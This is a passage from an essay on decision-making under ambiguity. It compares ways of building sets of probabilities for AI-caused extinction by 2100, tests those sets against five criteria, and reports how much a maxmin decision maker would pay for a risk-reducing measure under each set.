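In the running example, utility is measured in money, so the penalty is too. Suppose the two medians have no penalty and the 37% prior has a penalty of k. Without the measure, the 37% prior implies an expected loss of $3.7 trillion, which the penalty reduces to $3.7 trillion − k. The most it is worth paying for the measure stays at $370 billion until k reaches $3.06 trillion. It then falls by a dollar for each extra dollar of penalty, to $130 billion when k is $3.3 trillion and $30 billion when k is $3.4 trillion. Above $3.4 trillion,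 the 37% prior no longer affects the amount.

The decision can therefore depend on whether the penalty is $3 trillion or $3.4 trillion, and we can't determine which from the forecasts. For penalties based on relative entropy, the economist Strzalecki showed how to measure the size of the penalty from a person's choices. But *The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) shows that several penalty functions can fit the same choices when there is a limit to how good and how bad outcomes can be. Choices also show only how someone treats the 37% prior, and the evidence might not support treating it that way.

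A decision maker who cannot choose between several sets could use all of them. *Boolean Representations of Preferences under Ambiguity* (Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, 2019) studies a rule that finds an option's worst expected utility in each set and values the option at the highest of these. Applied to the four constructions for AI extinction by 2100, the rule uses the lowest of their upper probabilities, the 2.35% from the restricted weights, and so supports paying $10 billion but not $50 billion. A single optimistic set can determine the result, as a single pessimistic prior can under maxmin. For example, adding the set based on the best predictors would lower the figure to 0.24%, and the rule would no longer support paying $10 billion.

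### Five tests for a set

Every rule leaves someone a judgment to make, so it helps to have standards for the set itself. Five seem reasonable. The analyst should state how the set will be built before seeing the estimates. The range should respond to evidence, but no single person should be able to move it much. It should also be consistent across related events, and it should be neither vacuous nor falsely narrow.

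*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) recommends choosing plausible ranges before running an analysis. The IPCC's scale meets this standard, since its boundaries date from 2010. Group medians meet it if the organisers define the groups in advance. The 5% contamination, the limits of 0.25 and 0.75 on the weights and the 10-point margins do not meet it, because they are illustrations that nobody committed to beforehand.

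The range from the six steps is the most responsive to evidence, because settling one premise moves the whole range. A verbal category is the least responsive, because evidence that lowered a probability from 9% to one in a million would leave the range for "very unlikely" at 0–10% unless someone also changed the word. Medians change only if forecasters change their minds, and few did during the tournament.

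One person can hardly move a group median, and the middle 90% of more than a hundred forecasts is fairly stable too. The six-step range depends on one person, because Carlsmith supplied all the central estimates. In a contamination set, no single forecaster has much influence, but whoever chooses the contamination rate does.

It is harder to keep probabilities consistent across events. Medians for separate causes may not add up to the median for the total, and contamination can also produce inconsistent results. Applying 5% contamination separately to four mutually exclusive causes adds almost 20 percentage points to the sum of their upper probabilities, while applying it once to their joint distribution adds almost 5 points to the upper probability of the total. The six steps are more consistent because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises.

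The range from the restricted weights, 1.04% to 2.35%, looks too narrow because it excludes both of the medians that went into it. It also excludes an outside estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the average forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. The middle 90% of individual forecasts is too wide to be much help to anyone setting a budget, because its ends justify payments of $1 million and $370 billion.

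A set built from medians can also be too narrow. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports MIT's survey of 272 experts. Their median scores for expected harm cluster around "substantial", but they disagree sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. A set built from those medians can leave out most of this disagreement, even though catastrophic outcomes are the ones that matter here.

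*Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors* (2026) warns against the opposite error of relying on worst-case analyses, which were often too pessimistic to be informative in its simulations and a real application. It proposes using real-world evidence about how far assumptions tend to fail. That is good advice where such evidence exists, but for extinction there is little beyond the error rates in scientific papers.

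### Where the tests conflict

Taking the median keeps one person from having too much influence, but it can also make the range falsely narrow, because it excludes well-founded outlying forecasts as readily as careless ones.

It also conflicts with consistency. A consistent joint set requires each person's complete answers, but under maxmin the most pessimistic person then determines the upper probability. One compromise is to use the complete forecasts of a few people whose answers are close to their group's medians. Their answers can be consistent across events, and a single newcomer would rarely change which people are chosen. But somebody has to define "close", and this set would be narrow too.

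An analyst who commits to a construction in advance may also be unable to act on what they learn from the answers. Committing to a procedure instead of fixed numbers solves most of this problem, since new forecasts can then change the range. But the analyst may learn from the answers that the procedure was bad, for example because respondents understood "disempowerment" in different ways. The analyst can then correct the procedure and publish the results from both versions.

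### Reporting where the verdict changes

No construction passes every test, so it is more useful to report the sets for which a decision holds than to defend one set. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* suggests adding restrictions one at a time and reporting the result after each. Here each range lies inside the one above it.

| Restriction | Range | Most a maxmin decision maker would pay |
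|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | $1 trillion |
| Stay within the middle 90% of individual forecasts | 0.0001–37% | $370 billion |
| Use group medians, with 5% contamination for shared error | 0.36–7.85% | $78.5 billion |
| Assume no shared error | 0.38–3% | $30 billion |
| Give each group 25% to 75% of the weight | 1.04–2.35% | $23.5 billion |

Paying $100 billion stops being worthwhile when medians replace individual forecasts, and paying $50 billion does when the analyst rules out an error that all the experts share. Paying $10 billion remains worthwhile throughout. Under Bewley's rule, however, even $10 billion is justified only after the final restriction.

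An analyst can also be selective about which restrictions to list. *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (2018) proposes explicitly defining which choices a reasonable analyst could make and reporting the full range of results across them. If it is reasonable to use only the forecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts, the verdict at $10 billion is no longer robust, and the report should name that choice as the exception.

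Analysts can also publish the break-even values of α. With the group medians, the $10 billion measure is worth buying if α is above about 0.24. With 5% contamination, a $50 billion measure is worth buying if α is above about 0.62. Readers can use these figures without accepting maxmin. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, by Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, describes using sets of priors both to make decisions under ambiguity and to test how far conclusions depend on the prior.

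The threshold is still useful to a reader who rejects every set in the table. The measure in the running example is worth its $50 billion price only if the probability is above 5%, and the reader can compare that threshold with any estimate they trust. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses the same approach to study how high a probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth from AI.
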